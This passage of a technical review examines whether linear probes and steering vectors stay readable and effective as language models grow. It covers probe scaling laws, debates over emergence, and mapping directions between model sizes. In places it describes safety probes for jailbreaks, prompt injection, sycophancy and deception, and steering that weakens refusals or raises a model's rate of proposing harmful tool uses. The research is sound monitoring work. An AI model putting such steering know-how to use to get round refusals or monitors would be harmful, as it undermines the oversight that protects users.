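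The effect of width can reverse during training. In the small networks studied in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), activations first grouped inputs by meaning and later grouped them more by the label to be predicted. Wider networks showed the early pattern more strongly, but they also moved further towards the later one. A comparison could therefore favour either wide or narrow networks, depending on the stage of training.

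### An experiment to separate size from data

Researchers could separate the effects of model size and training data by training models of several sizes on several amounts of text and running the same probes on all of them. A concept should become decodable at the same size for every amount of text if only size matters, and after the same amount of text at every size if only data matter. The OLMo thresholds suggest that training on more text lowers the size required.

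*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) varies both network width and the amount of training data in a small experiment. Its networks, with widths from 8 to 64, learned an artificial command language from 4% to 64% of the available examples. Both variables changed the angles between the directions for different concepts. Repeating this with language models would be expensive, and checkpoints from one long run can't fully replace separate shorter runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and earlier checkpoints haven't been through that stage.

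A cheaper experiment would vary how often facts appear within a fixed amount of text. Researchers could invent relations with a few hundred subject–object pairs each, decide at random whether the pairs in a relation appear 250, 1,000 or 4,000 times, and train models of several sizes on the resulting text. Because the frequencies would be random, a consistent difference between frequent and rare relations would show that frequency itself matters, which Merullo and colleagues couldn't establish. Comparing the models would show how the required frequency changes with model size.

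Researchers could train pairs of models on the same true and false statements, grouping the false ones together for one model and scattering them at random for the other. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that tracking truth helps a model predict the text only when the false statements are grouped. If grouping lowered the model size at which a truth probe first works, that size would depend on how the text is arranged, even with the same facts and number of tokens.

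## Large probe sweeps: sudden onset or steady improvement

The number of labelled examples used to train a probe can change the model size at which a concept first appears decodable, as can the amount of pretraining text. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on models of many sizes, using between 32 and a million labels, which helps show whether probe scores jump at some size or improve steadily.

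The study probed 20 base models from five families: seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 72B), four each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, three of Ministral 3 and two of OLMo 3. It tested each model with ten different numbers of labels, repeated every setting three times, and scored each probe on 36,000 examples held out from training.

### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Public safety datasets were too small or too easy for this. On the 14 that Wu and Wei could check, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00, which leaves little of what Garg calls headroom. Wu and Wei therefore built six new datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label.

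| Dataset | What the probe has to detect | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | The answer, such as "United States Army" or "United States Marine Corps" for where someone served |
| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a false claim | The claim the user makes |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks a given rule | The rule |
| General harm | A harmful request | A few words, such as "twenty pound notes" or "stage money notes" |
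| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside text that pushes the model to comply | The request |
| Prompt injection | A harmful request inside an email, web page or other data that an AI agent reads | The request |

Each false answer in the truth data is the correct answer for someone or something else, so the answer alone does not reveal whether a statement is true. The statements cover 37 relations, such as place of birth and spouse, and the probe is tested on relations that were not in its training data.

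Wu and Wei compared two kinds of probe. The single-layer probe is logistic regression on the last token's activation at one layer. The all-layer probe, which they call CC++, uses activations from every layer, scores each token and takes the highest score after some smoothing. On Qwen2.5 7B, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### Two laws for probe error

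Wu and Wei measured error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. When they trained the all-layer probe on a million truth labels, the error fell from 0.18 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the 72B model. The seven sizes lie close to the curve

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. No model is more than 0.012 from the curve, and there is no size at which truth suddenly becomes readable.

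With fewer labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

Here D is the number of labels and B is 3,400. The last fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the model's best score that the probe has yet to close. It is 1 with no labels, ½ when D = B/√N, and approaches 0 as the number of labels grows. Because D and N appear in it only as D√N, quadrupling the model's size changes the fraction as much as doubling the number of labels.

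The second law fits less closely than the first, with a typical deviation of 0.030 from the 70 Qwen2.5 measurements and a largest deviation of 0.115. Both laws also describe the other families and tasks, but with different constants. Doubling model size multiplies the truth error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral 3. With the all-layer probe, the error fell as model size increased in all 30 combinations of task and family.

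Predicting larger models' error from smaller models is a good test for sudden onsets, because a jump at some size would make the predictions fail there. Wu and Wei fitted the first law to at least three of a family's smallest models and predicted the next larger model's error. The prediction was within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. They also used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3B, to predict the error of the 32B and 72B models. These predictions were within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when the error was assumed to stay at the 3B model's level. Predictions of whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million, were less accurate, with 47% within 0.02 of the next larger model's measured error.

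### How too few labels can create an onset

The table shows the AUROC that the fitted law gives for truth in the Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 7B | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 32B | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 72B | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

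If we count truth as decodable at an AUROC of 0.8 or higher, only the 72B model passes with 1,000 labels. With 10,000 labels, the onset drops to 3B, and with a million, every model passes. A researcher with 1,000 labels could compare the smallest and largest models and conclude that the 0.5B model barely represents truth, even though a probe trained on enough labels decodes it quite well.

The measured learning curves give the same three onsets. To reach an AUROC of 0.8, the probe needed about 480 labels on the 72B model, 3,100 on the 3B model, 11,000 on the 1.5B model and 310,000 on the 0.5B model. The law underestimates how much more a shortage of labels hurts the probe on the smallest model than on the largest. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its best score on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model. At 1,000 labels, the separate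 fits give AUROCs of about 0.54 for the 0.5B model and 0.86 for the 72B model.

The measured curves are also less regular than the law. The probe needed twice as many labels to reach 0.8 on the 7B model as on the 3B model, and more on the 32B model than on the 14B model. With 4,000 labels, truth would pass the test at 3B, 14B and 72B but fail at 7B and 32B, so comparing only two sizes is unreliable. With a million labels, the change in error between neighbouring Qwen2.5 models ranged from a 6% rise to a 33% fall per doubling of size.

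Using the same number of labels for every family doesn't make comparisons between them fair, either. For an 8B model, the fitted halfway point is about 140 labels in Qwen3.5 and 1,200 in Qwen2.5. With 1,000 labels, a probe on the Qwen3.5 model would be close to its best score, while a probe on the Qwen2.5 model would have made less than half of its possible improvement. Researchers can check for this problem by plotting the score against the number of labels and seeing whether it has levelled off at every model size.

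### Probes that read a single layer

The constants above belong to the all-layer probe, whereas most of the studies of language models in the earlier sections read one layer at a time. For the single-layer probe, Wu and Wei added a constant g to the second law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g/(B^g + (D√N)^g)

On Qwen2.5, g is 0.61 and B is 304. A value of g below 1 makes the error fall more gradually as labels are added, but the smaller B means the probe gets halfway to its best score sooner. The halfway point is about 1,800 labels for the 0.5B model and 15 for the 72B model. With 1,000 labels, the fits imply an AUROC of roughly 0.60 for the 0.5B model and 0.91 for the 72B model.

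On the smallest model, adding labels helps the single-layer probe less than the all-layer probe. Even with a million labels, the single-layer probe's AUROC on the 0.5B model is only about 0.74, which is 0.08 below the all-layer probe's. On the 72B model, the two probes are almost equal. With a pass mark of 0.8, the single-layer probe would therefore give an onset above 0.5B at every number of labels tested. That onset would depend on the choice of probe, since the all-layer probe passes on the 0.5B model with a million labels.

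The single-layer probe probably misses information at other layers or tokens, rather than nonlinearly encoded information in the activations it reads. Wu and Wei replaced it with a nonlinear classifier that had up to 256 hidden units, trained on a million labels for each of 13 base models, and found almost no average gain. But with 10,000 labels, a probe that could combine the last 64 tokens at one layer lowered the error by 0.046 on the 1.5B model and by 0.025 on the 32B model. Interference from superposition would produce this pattern, because pooling several tokens averages out noise, but the useful information might also be at an earlier token.

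The choice of layer can also exaggerate the effect of size. The best layer for decoding truth was 64% to 80% of the way through each Qwen2.5 model. With 100,000 labels, probing the last layer instead added 0.084 to the error on the 0.5B model but 0.018 on the 72B model. A study that probed only final layers would overstate the difference in error between these two models by about 0.07.

### Width, depth and knowledge

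The sweep includes three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, which helps separate the effect of width from that of depth. One pair is Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, which both have 28 layers but have widths of 1,536 and 3,584. Across the six tasks, the larger model of a pair had about 30% less error with the all-layer probe and 40% less with the single-layer probe. Probe scores can therefore improve without extra layers, and the law predicts almost the same reductions from parameter count alone.

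Larger models also need fewer labels, even though their probes have more weights to learn. The all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the 0.5B model and 655,360 on the 72B model. The number of labels needed to get halfway falls roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width. The variance of the interference falls in the same way in the theory section's example with random directions. Wu and Wei did not test whether interference explains their result, and the number of parameters fits their data about as well as width does.

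A simpler reason for part of the improvement is that larger models know more facts. A probe can't reliably detect that a statement about an obscure person's military service is false if the model never learned where that person served. The sycophancy data partly control for this, since they include only facts that the chat version of Qwen2.5 0.5B judged correctly. On these facts, the error fell even faster, by 25% per doubling of model size. However, only about 12% of the truth pairs passed this filter. If the model had answered "yes" or "no" at random, 25% would have passed, so some of the "known" facts may be lucky guesses.

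Training time also matters. On OLMo 3 7B, the single-layer probe's truth error with a million labels was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and 0.111 in the released base model. On the 32B model, the error was 0.103 at the end of the first stage, before its pretraining was complete, which is only slightly below that of the released 7B model.

### All-or-nothing scores

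The way researchers score a model can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. This argument comes from a debate about model abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the reported jumps come from the choice of metric.

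Suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and the chance p of getting each one right rises steadily with model size. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵.

| Chance that each token is correct | Chance that all five are correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
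| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle column stays near zero and then climbs quickly, while the last column improves by the same amount in each row. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they gave arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models. The share of exactly correct answers rose sharply with size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. Using too few test questions can make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly scores zero on more than a third of 100-question tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more test questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

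AUROC is less prone to this problem than accuracy, because it gives partial credit for every pair in the right order. But researchers bring the problem back when they only count how many tests a probe passes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, a score that rises smoothly as

z = a log s + b

where s is the model's scale. If we record only whether z is above a threshold τ, the result switches from 0 to 1 at a single size. Bao and colleagues did this when they counted the topics with an AUROC above 0.5. The binding probes in Pythia also had to choose one of 25 tasks, so their floor below 1B might look less abrupt if researchers measured the probability the probe gave to the correct task.

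A continuous score such as AUROC helps show how a representation changes, but it can still jump when the change is gradual, as in the earlier example of transfer to negated statements.

Several researchers have replied to Schaeffer and colleagues that some jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that discontinuities remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and tested them throughout training. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed around 25% until the models' loss on pretraining text fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The average probability of the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold. Another continuous measure,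 the Brier score, was already improving before that point, although Du and colleagues argue that this needn't reflect progress on the task.

Models of different sizes did about equally well in that study once they had reached the same loss. The threshold is therefore a level of loss, which developers can reach with more parameters or more training. If probe scores behave the same way, loss might predict when a concept becomes linearly decodable better than the number of parameters does, at least among models trained on similar text. The OLMo 3 checkpoints are compatible with this, but Wu and Wei fitted their laws to model size.

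Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random starting point and finds that their scores on adding long numbers fall into two clusters, even with a continuous measure. Most model families contain only one model of each size, so a jump between neighbouring sizes could be due to an unlucky starting point for the smaller model.

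*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations during single training runs. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network, for example, truth became linearly decodable abruptly during training. Because some jumps do come from the metric, each claimed onset is worth checking with a continuous score.

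### Random labels and Cover's theorem

We saw earlier that a linear probe can fit any labels on its training data if the activation is wide enough. This can suggest an onset when there is nothing to find. Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the chance that a linear classifier can perfectly separate m points with random yes-or-no labels. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives, it counts the labellings that a classifier with n adjustable weights can produce. Dividing that count by the 2^m possible labellings gives

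P = 2^(1−m) · [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−1)]

where C(m−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m−1. This is also the chance of getting fewer than n heads in m−1 tosses of a fair coin. For a linear probe, n is the width of the activation plus one for the constant b. The theorem assumes that the points have no special alignment, such as several lying on one line through the origin.

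*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains that P, the probability that a linear probe can fit random labels perfectly, is 1 when there are no more points than weights and exactly ½ when there are twice as many points as weights. With more points than that, P quickly becomes tiny. For example, a probe on Qwen2.5 72B, which has a width of 8,192, can always fit random labels on 5,000 activations. For the 0.5B model, which has a width of 896, P is the probability of getting fewer than 897 heads in 4,999 fair coin tosses. The expected number of heads is about 2,500, and the chance of getting so few is less than one in 10^480.

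The change between these extremes is abrupt. With the same 5,000 random labels, a perfect fit is almost impossible at the 3B model's width of 2,048 and almost certain at the 7B model's width of 3,584. Someone who mistook perfect training accuracy for evidence of a concept would conclude that these meaningless labels suddenly become decodable between 3B and 7B. With 1,500 examples, they would conclude that the labels are decodable at every size from 0.5B up.

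Wu and Wei scored their probes only on new examples, so a greater capacity to memorise can't explain why the larger models did better.

### Onsets that the sweep could miss

Wu and Wei provide strong evidence that results on the reading test for truth improve steadily between 0.5B and 72B, but a concept could have an onset below that range. Extending the Qwen2.5 law downwards gives an error of 0.5, which is chance, at about 4 million parameters. Nobody has checked whether the law holds that far, and the error might reach chance in models well above that size.

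A smooth average can also hide sudden onsets within the range of model sizes, as it can for grammaticality. The truth score combines many facts, each of which might become linearly decodable at a different model size. In the jailbreak data, one example in five contains a request written in code, such as with digits in place of letters. Small models may be unable to read some of these codes. If larger models learn to read a code at a certain size, the score for the whole dataset would rise only slightly. Separate learning curves for each relation and each code would make such jumps easier to find.

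The sweep also barely tests transfer. It tests truth probes on new relations, which is harder than testing them on new statements of a familiar kind and so goes slightly beyond a pure reading test. But every statement is a plain claim, with no "not", "and" or "or". The apparent onsets of truth in Llama 2, in transfer to negated statements and in the plots of number statements, both involved opposite kinds of claim. A general truth direction could still become stronger than competing features at some model size without causing a visible jump in Wu and Wei's curves.

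Wu and Wei did no interventions, so a direction could also start to affect the model's answers at a size where its AUROC hardly changes. They could run both missing tests on the seven Qwen2.5 models by adding negated statements and steering with the single-layer directions. Each direction has up to a million labels, so a failure in the small models probably wouldn't be due to too little training data for the probe.

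## Using probes and steering vectors from small models on larger ones

Wu and Wei's curves suggest that a truth probe that works on a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model will work better on the larger ones. We can't count on this for a concept with an onset, and how much goes wrong depends on what we take from the small model. We might take the vector itself, only the recipe for finding it (the labelled examples, the fitting method and the rules for choosing a layer and a strength), or just a conclusion, such as that a family of models doesn't represent a certain concept.

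### Vectors, recipes and conclusions

A vector from one model can't be used directly in a model of another size. Activations have 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, and even in two models of equal width the same entry can mean different things. Researchers therefore fit a map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's and apply it to the vector. If the small model lacks the concept, they can still compute a vector, because the average activations of any two groups of examples differ slightly. That vector will reflect chance and other differences between the groups.

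Suppose the small model's activation is a single number a, the plausibility of a statement, and the larger model's activation is (a, t), where t is the statement's truth. Both a and t have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r in the text we use to fit a linear map from the small model's activations to the larger model's. The best such map sends a to (a, ra), so it turns a steering vector of 1 in the small model into (1, r) in the larger one. If r = 0.3, adding this vector raises plausibility by 1 and truth by only 0.3.

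To use the small model's probe on the larger model, we need a map in the other direction, from (a, t) to a. The best such map drops t, so the probe measures only plausibility, even though the larger model also represents truth. Fitting the map on more text of the same kind wouldn't change this.

Rerunning the recipe on the larger model avoids this, since the new vector comes from activations that contain the concept. But we can't tune the recipe on a model that lacks the concept, because whichever layer and method score best there do so by chance. Even when both models have the concept, the settings may not carry over. In Llama 2, logistic regression found truth directions that strongly affected the model's answers at 70B but not at 13B. In *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), the best layer for a probe predicting whether a model would propose harmful actions was layer 26 of 32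 in Llama 3.1 8B but layer 78 of 80 in the 70B version.

If a concept becomes linearly decodable only above a certain model size, failing to find it in a smaller model does not show that it is also missing from larger ones. Positive results are safer, because a concept that a linear probe can read in a small model usually stays readable in larger models of the same family. However, the larger models may organise the concept differently. For example, steering against political refusals weakened safety refusals much more in 4B models than in an 80B model, so someone who studied only the 4B models might conclude that the two cannot be controlled separately.

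### What a small model may do with a concept

A small model may not represent the concept at all. The best candidate so far is binding in Pythia-410M, where linear probes barely beat their baseline, although nobody has ruled out that the model represents binding in a form linear probes can't read. If the concept is absent, a failed probe supports a conclusion only about that model size, since the same probe works on Pythia-1B. If a probe succeeds for a concept the model lacks, it must be detecting something else, so we should check the experiment for a flaw.

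Researchers can easily mistake a scoring problem for a missing concept. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested two small language models that aren't transformers, Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, on sums such as 2 + 5. Both got every sum wrong, and Billa concludes that arithmetic is genuinely absent from both. But Billa had to correct the scoring for Mistral 7B, which encodes a digit as two tokens, a space marker and the digit itself. The zero accuracy of Mamba and RWKV could have a similar cause.

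In other cases, the probe detects a surface feature that correlates with the concept. This is the most likely explanation for the truth probes on Llama 2 7B, which worked on plain statements but mostly ranked negated ones in reverse. Success on plain statements shows only that the model represents something correlated with truth in those statements. Training a probe the same way on a larger model may find truth or the same surface feature, because the training examples don't distinguish between them. The failure on negated statements shows that the examples are inadequate, but either model may still have a truth direction. Adding negated statements to the training data may remove the apparent size threshold.

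A probe can also read a concept that the model doesn't use, such as the board state in one-layer Othello networks. In that case, the probe's success is a good reason to try the same kind of monitor on a larger model. Failed steering on the small model is weak evidence about the larger one, which may have the extra layers it needs to use the concept. It may be weak evidence even about the small model, because steering can work at some layers and not others. In layers 0 to 2 of the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, Billa found a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests with 65% to 88% accuracy. Steering there didn't reduce refusals, but steering in layers 8 to 15 did. We should therefore try several layers before calling a concept unused.

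Qwen 1.5 0.5B has a linearly decodable representation of refusal and uses it. Finding both decodability and use is the best evidence available from a small model. It justifies expecting a similar direction in a larger model, but not an effect of the same size. For refusal, the same method also worked in models of up to 72B. When other evidence shows that a small model uses a concept but steering fails, the problem is probably the choice of vector, layer or strength. In Llama 2 13B, for example, logistic regression directions had weak effects, but difference-in-means directions worked.

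### Mapping directions from one model to another

To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same text, choose a layer in each, and look for a matrix A and a constant vector p that minimise the average distance between

A·h_small + p and h_large

where h_small and h_large are the two activations for the same token. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant should cancel:

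(A·h₁ + p) − (A·h₂ + p) = A·(h₁ − h₂)

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* describes a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, fitted on 10 million tokens. The researchers steered the 9B model with its own vectors and with mapped vectors from the 2B model, on 13 sets of two-choice questions about matters such as narcissism, openness and moral philosophy. For each question they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer. Across questions, the preferences under the two kinds of steering had an average correlation of 0.88, with a range of 0.73 to 0.98 for the different sets. (They did add p to the mapped vectors, which gives all of them the same extra component.)

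These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The same 9B model answers the same questions both times, and its preferences vary from question to question even without steering, so the correlation would be 1 if neither vector had any effect. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have shown how much of the agreement comes from the questions alone. A separate experiment on refusal is more convincing because it compared the model's behaviour over a range of steering strengths. The mapped vector changed refusals about as much as the model's own vector did, both from 2B to 9B and from 9B to 2B, although the researchers tested only 15 responses at each strength.

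Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between the activations of three pairs of models, in both directions. The fitting penalized changes to an activation that was mapped to the other model and back. To measure what the maps preserve, they ran the first part of one model, mapped the activation, and used the rest of the other model to finish the prediction. They also mapped the larger model's activation down to the smaller model's width and back up, then ran the rest of the larger model. The table gives the loss on ordinary text (lower is better).

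| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model starts, larger finishes | Larger model, mapped down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

Letting the larger model finish never worked better than running the smaller model on its own. For Gemma it was much worse, so the map must also lose or distort information that the 2B model's own later layers could use. The last column, which is more informative about onsets, shows that mapping activations into the smaller model's space and back barely raises GPT-2 medium's loss but raises Gemma 2 9B's by 13%, to above that of the 2B model. Some of what the 9B model stores at that layer has no linear counterpart in the 2B model, or at least none that this map captures.

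A probe trained on Pythia-70M nevertheless classified mapped activations from Pythia-160M about as accurately as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself, averaged over eight yes-or-no tasks. The smaller model could already do these tasks, so the experiment did not test concepts that become linearly decodable only in the larger model.

Steering was less consistent. Chen and colleagues used mapped vectors to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in other European languages. The mapped vectors did about as well as the model's own for some languages but hardly worked for others. They tended to work better for common languages. The 2B model may represent rarer languages poorly, or the map may be less accurate for them because the general web text used to fit it contains little of them.

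In the GPT-2 pair, features of sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, mostly transferred. Features of meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use many of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a map from a small model would miss the concepts most likely to become linearly decodable only above a certain size.

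Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models*, mainly used a nonlinear map. According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, the Oozeer team's results with affine maps were mixed or negative, and the team trained the maps on the same data as the steering vectors. A nonlinear map, like a nonlinear probe, can itself compute a concept that the small model does not encode linearly, so its success is weaker evidence that the small model has a direction for the concept.

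The largest gap in size so far is between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Bonás and colleagues studied models with access to tools, such as a function for screening job applicants, and looked for a direction related to proposing harmful uses of those tools. They used only harmless inputs to fit maps from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. Each map first reduces the smaller model's activation to 256 numbers, so a mapped direction can lie only in a 256-dimensional part of the larger space. The table shows how many percentage points steering towards harmful proposals added to their rate.

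| Larger model | Direction mapped from | Mapped direction | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Ministral 3 8B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

Steering the opposite way with mapped directions reduced the rate of harmful proposals by 7.7 points in Ministral and 35.2 in Llama. Neither source of directions was consistently better, and the Llama comparison used different strengths for the two. Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points, but a direction computed from shuffled labels raised the rate in Llama 3.1 70B by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction did. Such a direction is still a mixture of activations from tool-use prompts, so it may affect something more general than harmfulness. A large effect therefore doesn't establish that the map transferred the intended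 concept. Bonás and colleagues also needed test results from each larger model to choose a strength, even with mapped directions.

None of these studies tested a concept known to be missing from the smaller model. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B would be a good pair for such a test. A binding probe mapped from the 410M model should fail on the 1B model, even though a probe newly trained on the 1B model works. A probe for something both models represent, such as whether a text is in French, should still work after the same mapping.

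Even where two models agree overall, a map between them may miss fine distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models by checking whether sentences that are far apart in one are also far apart in another. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but about 0.10 over close neighbours. Distances between neighbours vary less, so noise may explain part of the drop.

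When the sentences given to one of the two models were altered, agreement fell most for changes to logical scope (what words such as "not" or "all" apply to) and much less for changes to who did what to whom. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that both models keep track of roles, which is close to what the binding experiments test.

### When a readable concept can be steered

Billa proposes a way to predict whether a difference-in-means vector will steer a model. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as though that layer were the last. For each layer, Billa computes

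A_lin = the share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest score

This requires no training. It should work because adding a vector d to the activation changes the token scores by roughly the scores that the final matrix assigns to d. If "Europe" gets a high score from d, steering along d should make "Europe" more likely.

Billa compared A_lin with steering effects on pairs of answers such as Europe and Asia, or loud and quiet. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a concept's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma 2 2B, the continent concept had an A_lin of 0.41, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.20. For loud and quiet, both values were about zero. The many concepts near zero on both measures inflate these correlations. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation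 was only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-2.8B, but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models.

An ordinary trained probe was a poor guide to where to steer. For a set of sequences such as months of the year, steering towards "November" at the layer where the probe did best raised that answer's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Billa reports that such probes were over 93% accurate at every layer and takes this as proof that linear readability doesn't imply steerability. The accuracy figure is weak support for this because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had "November" as the answer. If the probe's task was to pick these out, always predicting "no" would have been 98% accurate.

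Billa describes concepts as nonlinearly encoded when a trained nonlinear classifier can decode them but the logit lens can't. However, the logit lens uses only one fixed set of directions, so a linear probe might still decode these concepts using other directions.

Billa also ran 23 of the concepts through five Pythia models.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of highest A_lin | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
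| Concepts with A_lin above 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average steering effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

Billa calls the concepts in the middle row steerable, but the row counts readings, not successful interventions. The measured steering effect was as large at 410M as at 6.9B. On average, readings improve steadily with size in this family, while steering has no clear trend after the smallest model. Individual concepts could still have onsets that don't show up in the average.

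Researchers can use A_lin to screen concepts on a small model. Its values in Qwen2.5 1.5B predicted steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a rank correlation of 0.85. Screening this way works for making a shortlist, but it is risky for ruling concepts out. At least four of the 18 concepts that fell short of 0.1 in Pythia-160M passed it in Pythia-6.9B, so screening on the smallest model would have dropped them.

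In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) examined a concept that a probe can still read when steering fails. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer medical exam questions ten times each, and labeled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got that question right at least six times. A linear probe distinguished these from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. The AUROC was 0.67, so the signal is real but modest.

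Liu tried to correct the errors with 29 variants of linear steering on 1,273 questions, but none reliably helped. The main variant changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4). The same code could steer refusal, so a programming mistake is unlikely.

Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. By Liu's measure, 88% of the overthinking signal overlaps with a general direction from wrong answers to right ones, and steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu suggests that steering disrupts the model's reasoning because the reasoning depends on the same directions. Refusal showed almost no such overlap. Timing may matter too, since a probe at the end of the question could barely predict overthinking, which suggests that the signal forms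 while the model writes its answer.

Reading was still useful, since a related probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.61. When Liu discarded the 40% of answers the probe rated least likely to be correct, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points. Liu tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model might represent this kind of error more separately, in which case steering would start working at a larger model size than reading, but nobody has checked.

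### Checks before relying on a small model

The most basic precaution is to refit the vector at each size, choosing the layer again on separate data. Larger models generally need fewer labels, so a dataset big enough for a small model should usually be big enough for larger models in the same family. For tools that take a lot of computation to train, training can start from a version mapped from the smaller model. Chen and colleagues saved 30% to 50% of the computation for a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-160M by starting from one for Pythia-70M.

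Comparing a probe mapped from the small model with one refitted on the larger model can also reveal that a concept became linearly decodable between the two sizes. If the map transfers several familiar concepts with little loss, but the refitted probe does far better than the mapped one on another concept, the small model probably lacked that concept or relied on a correlated feature instead. Both probes could do equally well on plain examples by detecting the correlated feature, so the comparison should include negated and reworded examples.

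If a probe does badly on the negated or reworded examples, more varied training data may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on up to about 153,000 varied transcripts and found that the probes improved with more data and worked better on larger models.

Neither a good probe nor successful steering in a smaller model guarantees that steering will work in the larger one, so it has to be tested there. Given the results in Llama 2 13B, the difference in means is worth trying alongside logistic regression. The tests should include both random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels as controls, since only the shuffled labels revealed the problem in Llama 3.1 70B. They should also measure damage to other tasks.

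### Whether intermediate sizes give warning

Testing the sizes in between could warn us that a concept is about to become readable or that a method is about to stop working, mainly because many measures change gradually. Wu and Wei could usually predict the next model's probe error from the smaller ones, and the average A_lin in Pythia rises slightly with nearly every increase in model size. If a general truth direction grows steadily until it overtakes a competing feature, we could anticipate this by measuring the direction's length at each size, even though transfer to negated statements flips quickly.

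Binding in Pythia is the best reason to doubt that results from small models predict those from larger ones. Accuracy at 160M and 410M showed no trend that would have predicted the jump at 1B, although a finer measure might have shown a change at a smaller size.

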